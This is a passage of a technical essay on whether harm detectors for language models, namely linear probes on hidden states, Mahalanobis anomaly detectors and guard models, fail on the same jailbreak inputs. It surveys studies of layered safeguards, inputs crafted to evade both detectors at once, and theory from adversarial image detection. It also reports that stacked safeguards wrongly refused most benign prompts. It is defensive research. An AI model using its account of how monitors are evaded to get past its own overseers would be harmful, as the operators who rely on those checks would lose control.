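Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful inputs that the two detectors miss. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the misses, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged. The covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes is the share of cases in which both happen, minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of each outcome is √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the correlation by the two standard deviations gives the covariance, and adding p₁p₂ gives the share of joint misses.

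If each detector misses 10% of harmful inputs and the misses are independent, 1% of harmful inputs get past both. If the correlation between the misses, ρ, is 0.62, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.62 × 0.09, or about 6.6%. The second detector then catches only about a third of the harmful inputs that the first one misses, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

When two detectors have very different miss rates, even a low correlation between their misses can mean that the second detector adds little. On LLaMA3 8B, the probe that Chen and colleagues tested missed 9.5% of harmful inputs and Mahalanobis distance missed 59.1%. If those misses were independent, 5.6% of harmful inputs would get past both. The correlation can't go above 0.27, because the share missed by both can't exceed the 9.5% that the probe misses. At 0.27, Mahalanobis distance catches nothing that the probe misses.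 If two detectors each missed 10% and had the same correlation, the second would catch about two-thirds of what the first missed.

The formula describes a fixed collection of inputs. If an attacker starts producing different inputs, p₁, p₂ and ρ can all change.

### Measuring a stack of seven safeguards

Common security advice is to layer safeguards around a language model, on the assumption that they fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) argue in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that nobody had measured whether this is true for any pair of safeguards. They set out to measure it using seven safeguards and two open models, Vicuna 7B and the more cautious Llama 2 7B.

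Two of the seven were linear probes on the model's hidden states, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. A likelihood filter flagged text to which the model assigned low probability, and a token-anomaly statistic flagged text with unusual surface features. The fifth was a guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters trained to classify unsafe prompts and answers. The other two changed how the model responded. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and the other was an aggregator that ran the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and took a vote.

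The study's two anomaly detectors take text as input, not hidden states, so its results apply only by analogy to a probe paired with a hidden-state anomaly detector.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "these two safeguards fail together" can mean three different things:

- An attacker can get the same harmful request answered past each safeguard, using a different input for each.
- A single input gets past both.
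- An attacker who targets the assembled system gets through it.

The shared-miss formula applies when both safeguards see the same input. An adaptive attacker facing a deployed pair is a different case. We can't infer the results of either case from attacks on each safeguard separately, although those attacks are the easiest experiment to run.

#### Requests that are easy everywhere

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately with an automated search that used information about that safeguard, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the pairwise correlations between the lists of successes ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. On their own, these correlations look like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

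But the study also ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the successes in those runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two runs will tend to succeed on the same ones. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026. The three control correlations ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair was measurably above the control. The middle-layer probe and the token-anomaly statistic, the study's closest match to a probe paired with an anomaly detector, had a correlation of 0.631.

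The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment does not show that their agreement comes from the way they work. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily the undefended model answered each request, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs without the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The 0.62 in the shared-miss example above is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how often two detectors miss the same input.

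An automated grader judged whether each answer was harmful, and it made mistakes. One of the two researchers relabelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. With the new labels, the control correlation was 0.594 and none of the fifteen pairs exceeded it. A different kind of automated attack gave much lower correlations throughout, but again no pair was clearly above its control.

#### The same input for every safeguard

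To measure misses on shared inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all the safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts, so the results with either one were the same as with no safeguard. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

The number of blocked prompts can also be a poor measure of protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the pattern of successful attacks was almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965). Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but the correlation was 0.520, so it was stopping prompts that would have worked.

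#### Attacking the assembled system

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole combinations, using the either-fires rule for the members that can block an input. The table gives the results on Vicuna, pooled over 300 attempts per combination. The predicted rate is the share of requests that had succeeded against every member separately.

| Combination | Attack success | Predicted from separate attacks | Strongest member alone |
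|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together did better, cutting attack success from 65% to 57%, but the rate predicted from testing each one separately was 47%. With the guard model included, attacks succeeded too rarely for the differences to mean much.

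Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the members. For the pairs, luck may explain much of it. A request can fail in one run because the search was unlucky, and a prediction based on separate runs wrongly counts that failure as the safeguards' effect. Attacks on undefended Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time. If we take two such runs with a correlation of 0.620 and count only the requests that succeed in both, the shared-miss formula gives about 67%. Separate testing predicted the same rate for two of the pairs, although this calculation involves no safeguard.

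On Llama 2, the attack succeeded only about 15% of the time without safeguards, and the control correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too wide a range to serve as a baseline for comparing pairs. Together, the six safeguards other than the guard model let through 6.3% of attempts, which was no better than the 5.3% that the strongest of them let through alone. The rate predicted from testing them separately was 1.3%.

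Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable threshold to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions, but false alarms were much more common than those settings would suggest. On benign prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the middle-layer probe blocked 26%. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of those prompts, compared with 8% for the model alone. Only 60% were refused by at least one safeguard running alone, so combining the safeguards caused refusals that none of them produced separately. The full system also refused 398 of another 400 benign prompts, taken from a benchmark that tests for excessive refusals.

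#### A good ranking and no blocks

The middle-layer probe separated harmful prompts from benign ones on Vicuna with an AUROC of 0.933, and it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. It blocked none of the 300 prompts from the search that targeted it. Their highest score was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. The early-layer probe was largely detecting topic, since it separated two collections of harmless text (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones (0.643).

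If neither alarm fires on an input, the combination misses it, however the two alarms are correlated. When an adaptive attacker drives the probe's recall to zero, a rule that flags an input if either alarm fires catches only what the anomaly detector catches at the threshold its share of the budget allows.

The guard model was the only safeguard that stopped most attacks, but how well it worked also depended on the attack. The first attack got through 3% of the time and the second 19%, even though the second used about a thirtieth as many tries per request and was less successful against every other safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a figure for how well safeguards complement each other means little unless it is reported with both the attack and the model.

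### When the second monitor uses different evidence

A more encouraging result comes from work on prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions that override the application developer's. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, trained a linear probe on one late layer of Qwen3 4B and compared it with a separate text classifier. To make the test harder, they used benign queries with the kind of words found in real injections. The probe's AUROC was 0.993 and the text classifier's was 0.709.

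They then tested both on inputs that targeted the probe and still got the model to comply. The table gives recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Ordinary injections | Inputs aimed at the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.000 | 0.475 |
| Text classifier | 0.625 | 0.600 |

The text classifier outperforms the probe once someone targets the probe. On ordinary injections, it seems to waste the false-alarm budget, because it misses 37.5% of them and the probe misses none. An operator who chose monitors by those results would have left the text classifier out.

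The probe misses 52.5% of the targeted inputs and the text classifier misses 40%, so the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If the misses were independent, it would be 21%. Because the inputs were aimed at only one of the two monitors, the result shows that evading the probe didn't carry over to the text classifier, but it doesn't show that an attacker would fail against both. Wen and colleagues recommend the probe as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a defence on its own.

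The text classifier probably held up because it processes the words with its own network, so an input can change Qwen3's hidden states in a way that fools the probe but barely changes the classifier's score. A probe and an anomaly detector at the same layer don't have that separation, because both scores are functions of the same vector. In the 1,000-dimension example, moving a harmful state back along the probe's direction until its score matches the benign average lowers that score by four standard deviations and also lowers the Mahalanobis distance.

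## Whether a harmful input can look ordinary

The 1,000-dimension example includes no language model, so it can't show whether a model would still give a harmful answer once its hidden state had moved back among the benign ones. The first premise of the argument for pairing is that harmful behaviour always comes with hidden states unlike those of benign use. If that is true, the model would not give a harmful answer.

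A prompt that reliably leads to a harmful reply must differ somewhere in the hidden states it produces from one that reliably leads to a harmless reply. The model computes its reply from those states, so two prompts with identical states at every layer and token would be equally likely to lead to any given reply.

But a monitor reads only a small part of what the model computes. Derya and Sunar note that Mahalanobis-type detectors for language models typically use one layer and one token position. The model also draws on the hidden states of earlier tokens as it writes its reply, so two prompts could look the same at the monitored position and still lead to different replies. Even if the states at that position differ, the detector flags the input only if the difference pushes its score over the threshold. The pairing argument therefore depends on a stronger premise, that harm always shows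 up in the activations the detectors read and in a form that at least one of them measures.

### Evading one detector and passing the other

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that harmful inputs designed to look typical to an anomaly detector often also passed probes applied to the prompt. Inputs designed to pass a probe generally did not pass anomaly detectors.

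Some inputs passed both detectors, so the stronger version of the premise is false. How useful each detector is also depends on which one an attacker targets. The probe was much stronger in Chen and colleagues' tests, but the anomaly detector is the useful one against an attacker who targets only the probe. If the attacker targets the anomaly detector, the probe may add little, because inputs that evade the anomaly detector often evade the probe too.

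Bailey and colleagues observed the transfer, but they call their geometric explanation for it speculation. To pass an anomaly detector, a hidden state has to lie close to the benign ones, and states in the middle of the benign cluster tend to be on the probe's benign side. An input that only has to pass the probe can end up anywhere on the benign side of a flat boundary, including far from any benign state, where an anomaly detector would flag it.

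The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the shapes of the two acceptance regions. This is easier to see with another way of writing the Mahalanobis distance, which *Outlyingness* (2017), a statistics paper on why a point counts as an outlier, uses to find the direction in which the point stands out most:

D(x) = the largest value of |a · (x − μ)| / √(aᵀΣa) over all directions a

The denominator is the standard deviation of the benign data along a, so D is the number of standard deviations between x and the benign mean in the direction where x is most unusual. The probe's direction is one of the possible directions, so a limit on D also limits how far a state can go along it, but very loosely. In the 1,000-dimension example, the limit is √1,107, or about 33 standard deviations, while the probe flags anything above 2.33. A typical harmful state in that example, four standard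 deviations along the probe's direction, passes the anomaly detector but triggers the probe.

Even without assuming Gaussian data, an input that passes the anomaly detector can still trigger the probe. In Chen and colleagues' test on LLaMA3 8B, the anomaly detector's recall was 49.6 points lower than the probe's at the same false-positive rate, so at least 49.6% of the harmful inputs passed the anomaly detector but triggered the probe. (Both detectors read the end of the reply, not the prompt.) The transfer is therefore an empirical fact about particular inputs, models and detectors, and another pair of detectors might not show it.

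Many ordinary harmful inputs are typical enough to pass the anomaly detector but still trigger the probe. Inputs shaped to evade the anomaly detector may evade the probe too because their hidden states had to move a long way. If a hidden state moves straight towards the benign mean, its deviation shrinks by the same proportion in every direction, including the probe's. Suppose a harmful state starts at a distance of 66 from the mean, about twice the anomaly threshold, and four standard deviations along the probe's direction. When its distance has halved to 33, its probe score has halved to 2, and it passes both detectors. If its probe score had started at 6, the score would still be 3 and the probe would flag it. A prompt can't move a hidden state in a straight line at will, so this describes a tendency at most.

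Moving a harmful input's hidden state back along the probe's direction alone makes it look more typical. If inputs written to evade a probe still look unusual, the likely reason is that changing a prompt to lower the probe's score, a single weighted sum, also changes the hidden state in many other directions that the score doesn't limit. The anomaly detector then catches those side effects, and this protection may disappear once an attacker also tries to keep them small.

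### The three conditions for joint evasion

An input must meet three conditions to beat the pair:

1. Its hidden state stays on the probe's benign side.
2. Its hidden state stays typical of benign use.
3. The model still produces the harmful behaviour.

Any two of the three conditions, a low probe score, an ordinary state and a harmful answer, can occur together. Ordinary benign requests have a low probe score and an ordinary state. One probe blocked none of the 300 prompts aimed at it, so a harmful answer doesn't require a high probe score. Mahalanobis distance missed some harmful inputs on LLaMA3, so a harmful answer doesn't require an unusual state either. The two detectors together catch every harmful input only if no input can meet all three conditions.

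That could be true of some model. Suppose the model in the 1,000-dimension example gave a harmful answer only if the probe's score was at least 3 or the squared distance was at least 1,200. Each detector alone would miss some harmful inputs, but the other would catch those. If the model can also give a harmful answer at a score of 1 and a squared distance of 1,000, both detectors miss that input. Fitting a probe or a Gaussian to hidden states doesn't affect which answers those states lead to, so whether a harmful input can look ordinary depends entirely on the model.

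To stay on the probe's benign side, a state can't have too much of the one component that distinguished known harm in the training data. To stay typical, it can't depart too far from the benign data overall, and this is the only condition that restricts every direction at once. The input must also produce the behaviour, which rules out the easiest way to satisfy both detectors, turning the request into a harmless one. This requirement also rules out inputs that confuse the model so badly that its answer is useless.

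An anomaly detector could be somewhat stricter than the usual Mahalanobis threshold by also rejecting inputs that are too close to the benign mean. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) argues that, with many dimensions, a point very close to the mean is also an outlier, because almost no real data point is average in every respect. In the 1,000-dimension example, a squared distance of 800 is more than four standard deviations below the benign average, yet the usual threshold accepts it. A two-sided rule with the same 1% false-positive rate would accept only squared distances between about 889 and 1,119.

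Such a rule would catch inputs that were made to look typical but ended up too close to the mean. The three conditions would still be compatible, since a harmful state could also have an ordinary amount of variation. The rule would also raise the upper limit slightly, from 1,107 to 1,119, so the detector would miss a few more inputs that are too far from the mean.

### Successful jailbreaks can score as less harmful

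*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that successful jailbreaks scored lower for harmfulness than failed ones, even though the attacks weren't aimed at any monitor. This is some evidence that a harmful input can look ordinary, because if a model had to register a request as harmful before answering it harmfully, we might expect successful jailbreaks to score at least as high as failed ones.

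Researchers took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, prepared a plain version and a jailbreak-style version of each, and recorded LLaMA 3.1 8B's answers. They scored the prompts with a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from the model's attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others. The jailbreak wording raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully from 5% to 27%, and the classifier's AUROC for separating harmful requests from benign ones fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

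Among the 100 harmful requests with jailbreak wording, the AUROC for separating the 27 successes from the 73 failures was 0.220, so successes generally scored lower than failures. A filter with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%), which is still better than blocking prompts at random. The classifier uses attention weights rather than the hidden states that a standard probe uses, but Luo and colleagues saw the same reversal with other internal signals, on three target models and with two independent judges.

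A second classifier, trained on the same internal features but with labels for success and failure, could tell successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.930, or 0.875 on a type of jailbreak wording absent from its training data. The features therefore did contain a sign of success, but the harmfulness score measured something else. However, a developer needs labelled examples of successful attacks to train the second classifier, and the anomaly detector was supposed to make such examples unnecessary.

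Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, suggest a way to understand results like this. They treat a monitor's score as a mixture:

score = a × J + b × P + noise

J is the model's judgment of how harmful the request is, and P rises with the probability that the model will refuse it. On ordinary data the two are hard to tell apart, because models mostly refuse harmful requests. But a jailbreak works by making refusal less likely, which lowers P. If b is large, this also lowers the score, which would explain why successful attacks ranked below failed ones.

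To find out which part dominates, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on prompts that one model refused and the other answered. For each model, they computed the AUROC of its monitor for predicting that model's own refusals, then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. The result would be 0 if both monitors gave every prompt the same score, because the models made opposite decisions on each prompt and the two AUROCs would therefore sum to 1. A direct reading of each model's probability of refusing gave 0.45 to 0.49.

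Across 15 open models, monitors that read the last token of the user's request were largely independent of refusal, as a measure of harm should be, but they did badly on reworded prompts. A classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than Latent Guard, an existing monitor of this type, on every model. Monitors that read the last token before the reply did better. They caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-positive rate. But that gain tracked whether the models refused, so an attack that prevents refusal would probably weaken the monitor too.

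### Harmful prompts among benign ones

A state with a low harmfulness score could still be unusual enough for the anomaly detector to flag. Whether jailbreaks also end up close to benign prompts seems to depend on the kind of jailbreak.

*HARC* (2026) measured hidden states along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, at positions in the prompt and in the reply. "DAN" prompts lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, did roughly the opposite, making the harmfulness signal negative while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, lowered both signals, and its prompts clustered closely with benign ones. A probe along either direction would have little signal for detecting CodeAttack, even though nobody designed the attack to evade a probe. However,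 a state that is typical along these two directions may be unusual along the thousands of others, so this isn't yet evidence that a Mahalanobis detector would pass it.

*TERM* (2026) plotted LLaMA 3.1 8B's representations of jailbreak prompts alongside those of four sets of benign prompts. Some families of jailbreak formed their own clusters, while others lay close to the benign prompts, and no single region contained all the jailbreaks. The plots used t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions and distorts distances, so *TERM* treats them as qualitative illustrations and not as a measurement of how separable the groups are.

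Whether a harmful input looks ordinary also depends on the layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compared each prompt with known benign and malicious examples at each layer. Jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated attack, were closer to the malicious examples in early layers but drifted towards the benign region in deeper ones. A monitor at a deep layer might therefore classify such a prompt as ordinary while one at an early layer flags it. The paper's detector checks whether a prompt's path across all the layers is unusual, which clearly separated these jailbreaks from benign prompts.

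### Signals that survive a jailbreak

The best evidence for the view that harm leaves a trace comes from studies in which the model complied and a sign of harm remained. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (June 2026) examined attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. From about 10,000 attack attempts on each model, they kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left 176 pairs for LLaMA3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

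A jailbreak can disable refusal without removing every sign of harm. In LLaMA3, successful jailbreaks weakened the contribution of 21 heads to the refusal direction, most of them in the first few layers. Another 17 heads, in the middle layers, contributed more under attack than on the plain request. The wording the jailbreak added caused most of the difference between the two groups, while the words of the harmful request affected both about equally. When the researchers suppressed the 21 early heads, the model complied with 99.5% of harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, compared with 4.0% when they suppressed random heads.

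Yin and colleagues also built a detector from internal signals of this sort. It needs no training in the usual sense, but it uses labelled examples to choose its components and threshold, so it belongs with the probes. They measured its F1 score, averaged over the harmful and benign classes, where 1 is perfect. On ten public test sets with LLaMA3, the detector scored 0.888 and the model's own refusals scored 0.797. On one set of adversarial prompts with Gemma 2B, the detector scored 0.976 and the refusals scored 0.270.

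The middle-layer signals persisted under jailbreaks, but their average strength was 28% lower than on the plain harmful requests for LLaMA3 and 44% lower for Llama 2. The detector also wrongly flagged about 58% of a set of difficult benign prompts, though LLaMA3 by itself did worse on them.

None of the attacks in this study targeted the detector. The researchers used public benchmarks and standard jailbreaks, which are designed to overcome refusal. An attacker who only wants the model to comply has no reason to lower a middle-layer signal that doesn't prevent compliance. The results show that an attack can succeed without erasing the signal, but not that an attack designed to erase it would fail.

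Other evidence for persistent traces has similar limits:

- *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply. On Qwen2.5 7B, the refusal rate fell from 0.98 to 0.24 while a harm probe on the prompt kept an AUC of 1.00. But the attack acts after the model has read the prompt, so it had no way to change the probe's reading.
- *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a masked reply over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The median harm score was 0.9984 when the model complied with a harmful request and 0.0079 when it refused a benign one. This suggests that the score mostly tracks harm and not refusal, although a tenth of benign refusals scored above 0.917.
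- *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that jailbreaks of LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that takes images as well as text, formed a region separate from both benign and refused inputs. A linear classifier could tell the three apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.
- Kadali and Papalexakis could separate jailbreaks from benign prompts in the early layers. Their jailbreaks were mostly role-play, changes of persona and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, so the classifier may have been detecting that style of writing.

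These findings are consistent with the joint evasion result. Harm often leaves a trace in the hidden states when nobody tries to remove it. The pairing argument depends on that trace staying detectable even when someone tries to remove it, and Bailey and colleagues found inputs for which it didn't.

Their transfer result concerns probes that read the prompt, so a monitor that reads the reply might still catch some of these inputs. In the *HARC* measurements, DAN and PAIR regained strong harmfulness and refusal signals once the model began to answer. These signals came too late to change the model's response, but a separate monitor could still have stopped the output. CodeAttack, which had looked benign in the prompt, moved away from the benign states during the reply, but into a different region from the other harmful replies. A probe trained on typical harmful replies could therefore miss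 it, while an anomaly detector fitted to benign replies might flag it.

Each additional check also raises the overall false-alarm rate. If a monitor checked all 32 layers of LLaMA3 8B, and each check independently flagged 1% of benign inputs, more than a quarter of benign inputs would trigger at least one alarm. The actual share would be lower because neighbouring layers give similar scores.

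## Why detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as classifying them

Researchers tried to protect image classifiers with detectors well before language models became the main concern. Changes too slight for people to see can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Classifiers that correctly label these altered images, called adversarial examples, have proved very hard to build. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting them is not much easier, even though a detector only has to flag an image so that the system can decline to label it.

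### A system that may answer or reject

A classifier with a detector attached is a single system that either gives an image one of the usual labels or rejects it. The theorem compares this system with a plain classifier, which must always give a label.

The comparison requires a measure of distance between inputs, and ε is the largest distance an attacker may move an input. For images, ε often limits the change to each pixel value, so ε = 8/255 means each value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

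A plain classifier is robust on an image if it gives the correct label to every version within ε, including the original. A system with a detector is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. It must not reject the original, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust.

Suppose a system with a detector gets a share α of unaltered inputs wrong, and is not robust to changes of size ε on a share β. The theorem gives a plain classifier that gets at most α of unaltered inputs wrong and fails to be robust to changes of size ε/2 on at most β. The classifier works like this:

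1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it does not reject, and use that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

### The proof on a number line

Suppose the inputs are numbers. The unaltered ones are 0, whose correct label is "low", and 10, whose correct label is "high". The system answers "low" below 1 and "high" from 9 upwards, and rejects everything in between. It is robust to changes of up to 8, because an attacker can raise 0 only to 8 and lower 10 only to 2, and neither change is large enough to get the wrong label.

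The theorem guarantees a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 4. If an attacker moves 0 to 4, the original system rejects 4, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only numbers in that range that the system doesn't reject are those below 1, so the classifier correctly answers "low". If the attacker could move 0 to 6, the original system would still reject the input, but the classifier would search from 2 to 10, find only "high", and give the wrong answer.

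In general, every mistake by the classifier reveals a mistake by the system. Suppose an attacker moves an input x by at most ε/2 to x̂, and the classifier mislabels x̂. The wrong label came from one of the three steps.

- If it came from step 1, the system itself mislabelled x̂, which is within ε of x. The system is not robust on x.
- If it came from step 2, the system mislabelled some input x′ within ε/2 of x̂. The distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the attacker could have used x′ against the system directly.
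- If it came from step 3, the system rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes x, and rejecting an unaltered input counts as a failure.

The classifier therefore fails at ε/2 only where the system fails at ε, so its failure rate is at most β. On unaltered inputs, it returns the system's label whenever the system gives one, so its error rate there is at most α. The second case relies on the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never greater than the length of a route through a third.

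Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing whichever of the two is closer, so the code detects twice as many errors as it can correct.

The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust to changes of ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. In the example, a classifier that splits the line at 5 is robust to changes of 4, and this rule turns it back into the original system. The conversion can reduce accuracy because the new system may reject unaltered inputs near the boundary. Its guaranteed accuracy on unaltered inputs is only as high as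 the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### Why a slow classifier would be surprising

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 pixel values per image. If each value can move by up to four steps in either direction, there are up to about 10^2,931 images to search.

The classifier is still interesting because it needs no more training data than the system it is built from, and it does all its extra computation when it labels an image. Tramèr argues that robust classification is limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. A classifier trained on altered CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels can learn to label every altered training image correctly, but it does much worse on new ones. Nobody knows how to fix that with a longer search when labeling an image. A detector that implied a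 far better slow classifier would therefore be about as surprising as a far better ordinary classifier.

This part is an unproven judgement. Tramèr acknowledges that unlimited computing power might help, and that it does help with some artificial problems built from cryptography. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, so computing power seems to be a constraint as well. But that estimate does not show that a search by an already trained system would help.

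Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255. At twice those sizes (8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector), the certified accuracies were 33% and 32%.

### Fourteen detectors and what they implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. It could be higher because the subtraction may count the same image twice. He then looked up the best classifier known for changes half as large.

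In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a slow classifier better than any that existed. The table shows four of those 12 cases and the two exceptions. Where ε is a fraction, it limits the change to each pixel value. Elsewhere, it limits the straight-line distance between the two images.

| Detector | Images | ε | Claimed accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
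| Mahalanobis distance, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Anomaly detector, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Anomaly detector, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Statistical test, 2019 (exception) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Attribution method, 2019 (exception) | ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The margin over the best classifier varied widely among the 12. One detector for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, implied an accuracy of 7% when the best classifier had 5%. At the other extreme, the claimed accuracy of the 2021 detector on handwritten digits was also at least 74% for changes large enough to let an attacker replace one digit with another, since they exceeded the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

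The theorem doesn't prove that any particular claim about a detector is false, since the detector's developers may have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing. More likely, most developers tested their detector on a fixed set of attacks and treated the result as if it held for every attack.

The Mahalanobis claim implied a classifier with 81% accuracy for changes up to 10/255, and more recent classifiers still fall short of that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on a public leaderboard at 75.28% for changes up to 8/255, and that classifier's accuracy at 10/255 can't be higher.

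### How the image detectors fared

Two early image detectors closely resemble the detectors now used on language models. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) combined two scores. One estimated how densely normal data surrounded an image in the classifier's last hidden layer, and the other measured the classifier's uncertainty. They argued that the two scores handled complementary situations, which is also the argument for pairing a probe with an anomaly detector. The AUROC was 0.9 or higher in some tests.

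The same year, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods, including both of these scores. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the method. Against an attacker who did, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. One method caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it and none when the attacker knew about it. To evade it, the attacker had to change the images only about 10% more.

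*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector in the table. The detector fits a Gaussian to the hidden states of each image category, with one covariance shared by all categories, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest category. With 5% of normal images wrongly flagged, it caught 95.8% of the images from one standard attack that was not aimed at the detector, compared with 82.9% for the previous best method.

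Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, altered images specifically to fool out-of-distribution detectors. Changing each pixel value by a single step made Mahalanobis distance and several other detectors fail badly. The attacks made detectors mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones and vice versa. Training on altered images of both kinds helped considerably.

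By 2020, developers had begun to test their defences against attackers who knew how they worked, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences whose developers had already tried such tests. A defence also needs a new test each time its developers change it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing a final attack after the defence is complete, and compares this to evaluating a model on data held back from training.

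*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) found that small image changes fooled even detectors built on the most powerful vision models of the time. Combining several detectors was one of the two measures that helped most, which is mildly encouraging for pairing a probe with an anomaly detector, but even the strongest systems remained severely vulnerable.

Rejection may help more if the system adapts to its inputs. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let a system learn from the unlabelled test images, including attacked ones, before answering. It scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 for changes up to 8/255, counting rejections of altered images as successes. The best ordinary classifier they cite scored 66.6%. By Tramèr's conversion, though, the fairer comparison is with a classifier at 4/255, where he put the best accuracy at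 79%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rejection helps more than the theorem implies.

Mahalanobis distance is still used as a baseline, including in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested it in a setting the theorem does not cover, using images changed so much that people could no longer recognise them, although the classifier kept its original label. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of the changed ones, but an attacker who took the detector into account evaded it with no loss of success. A detector can therefore fail against informed attackers even when the size of the changes is unlimited, as it is with prompts.

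### Prompts have no natural ε

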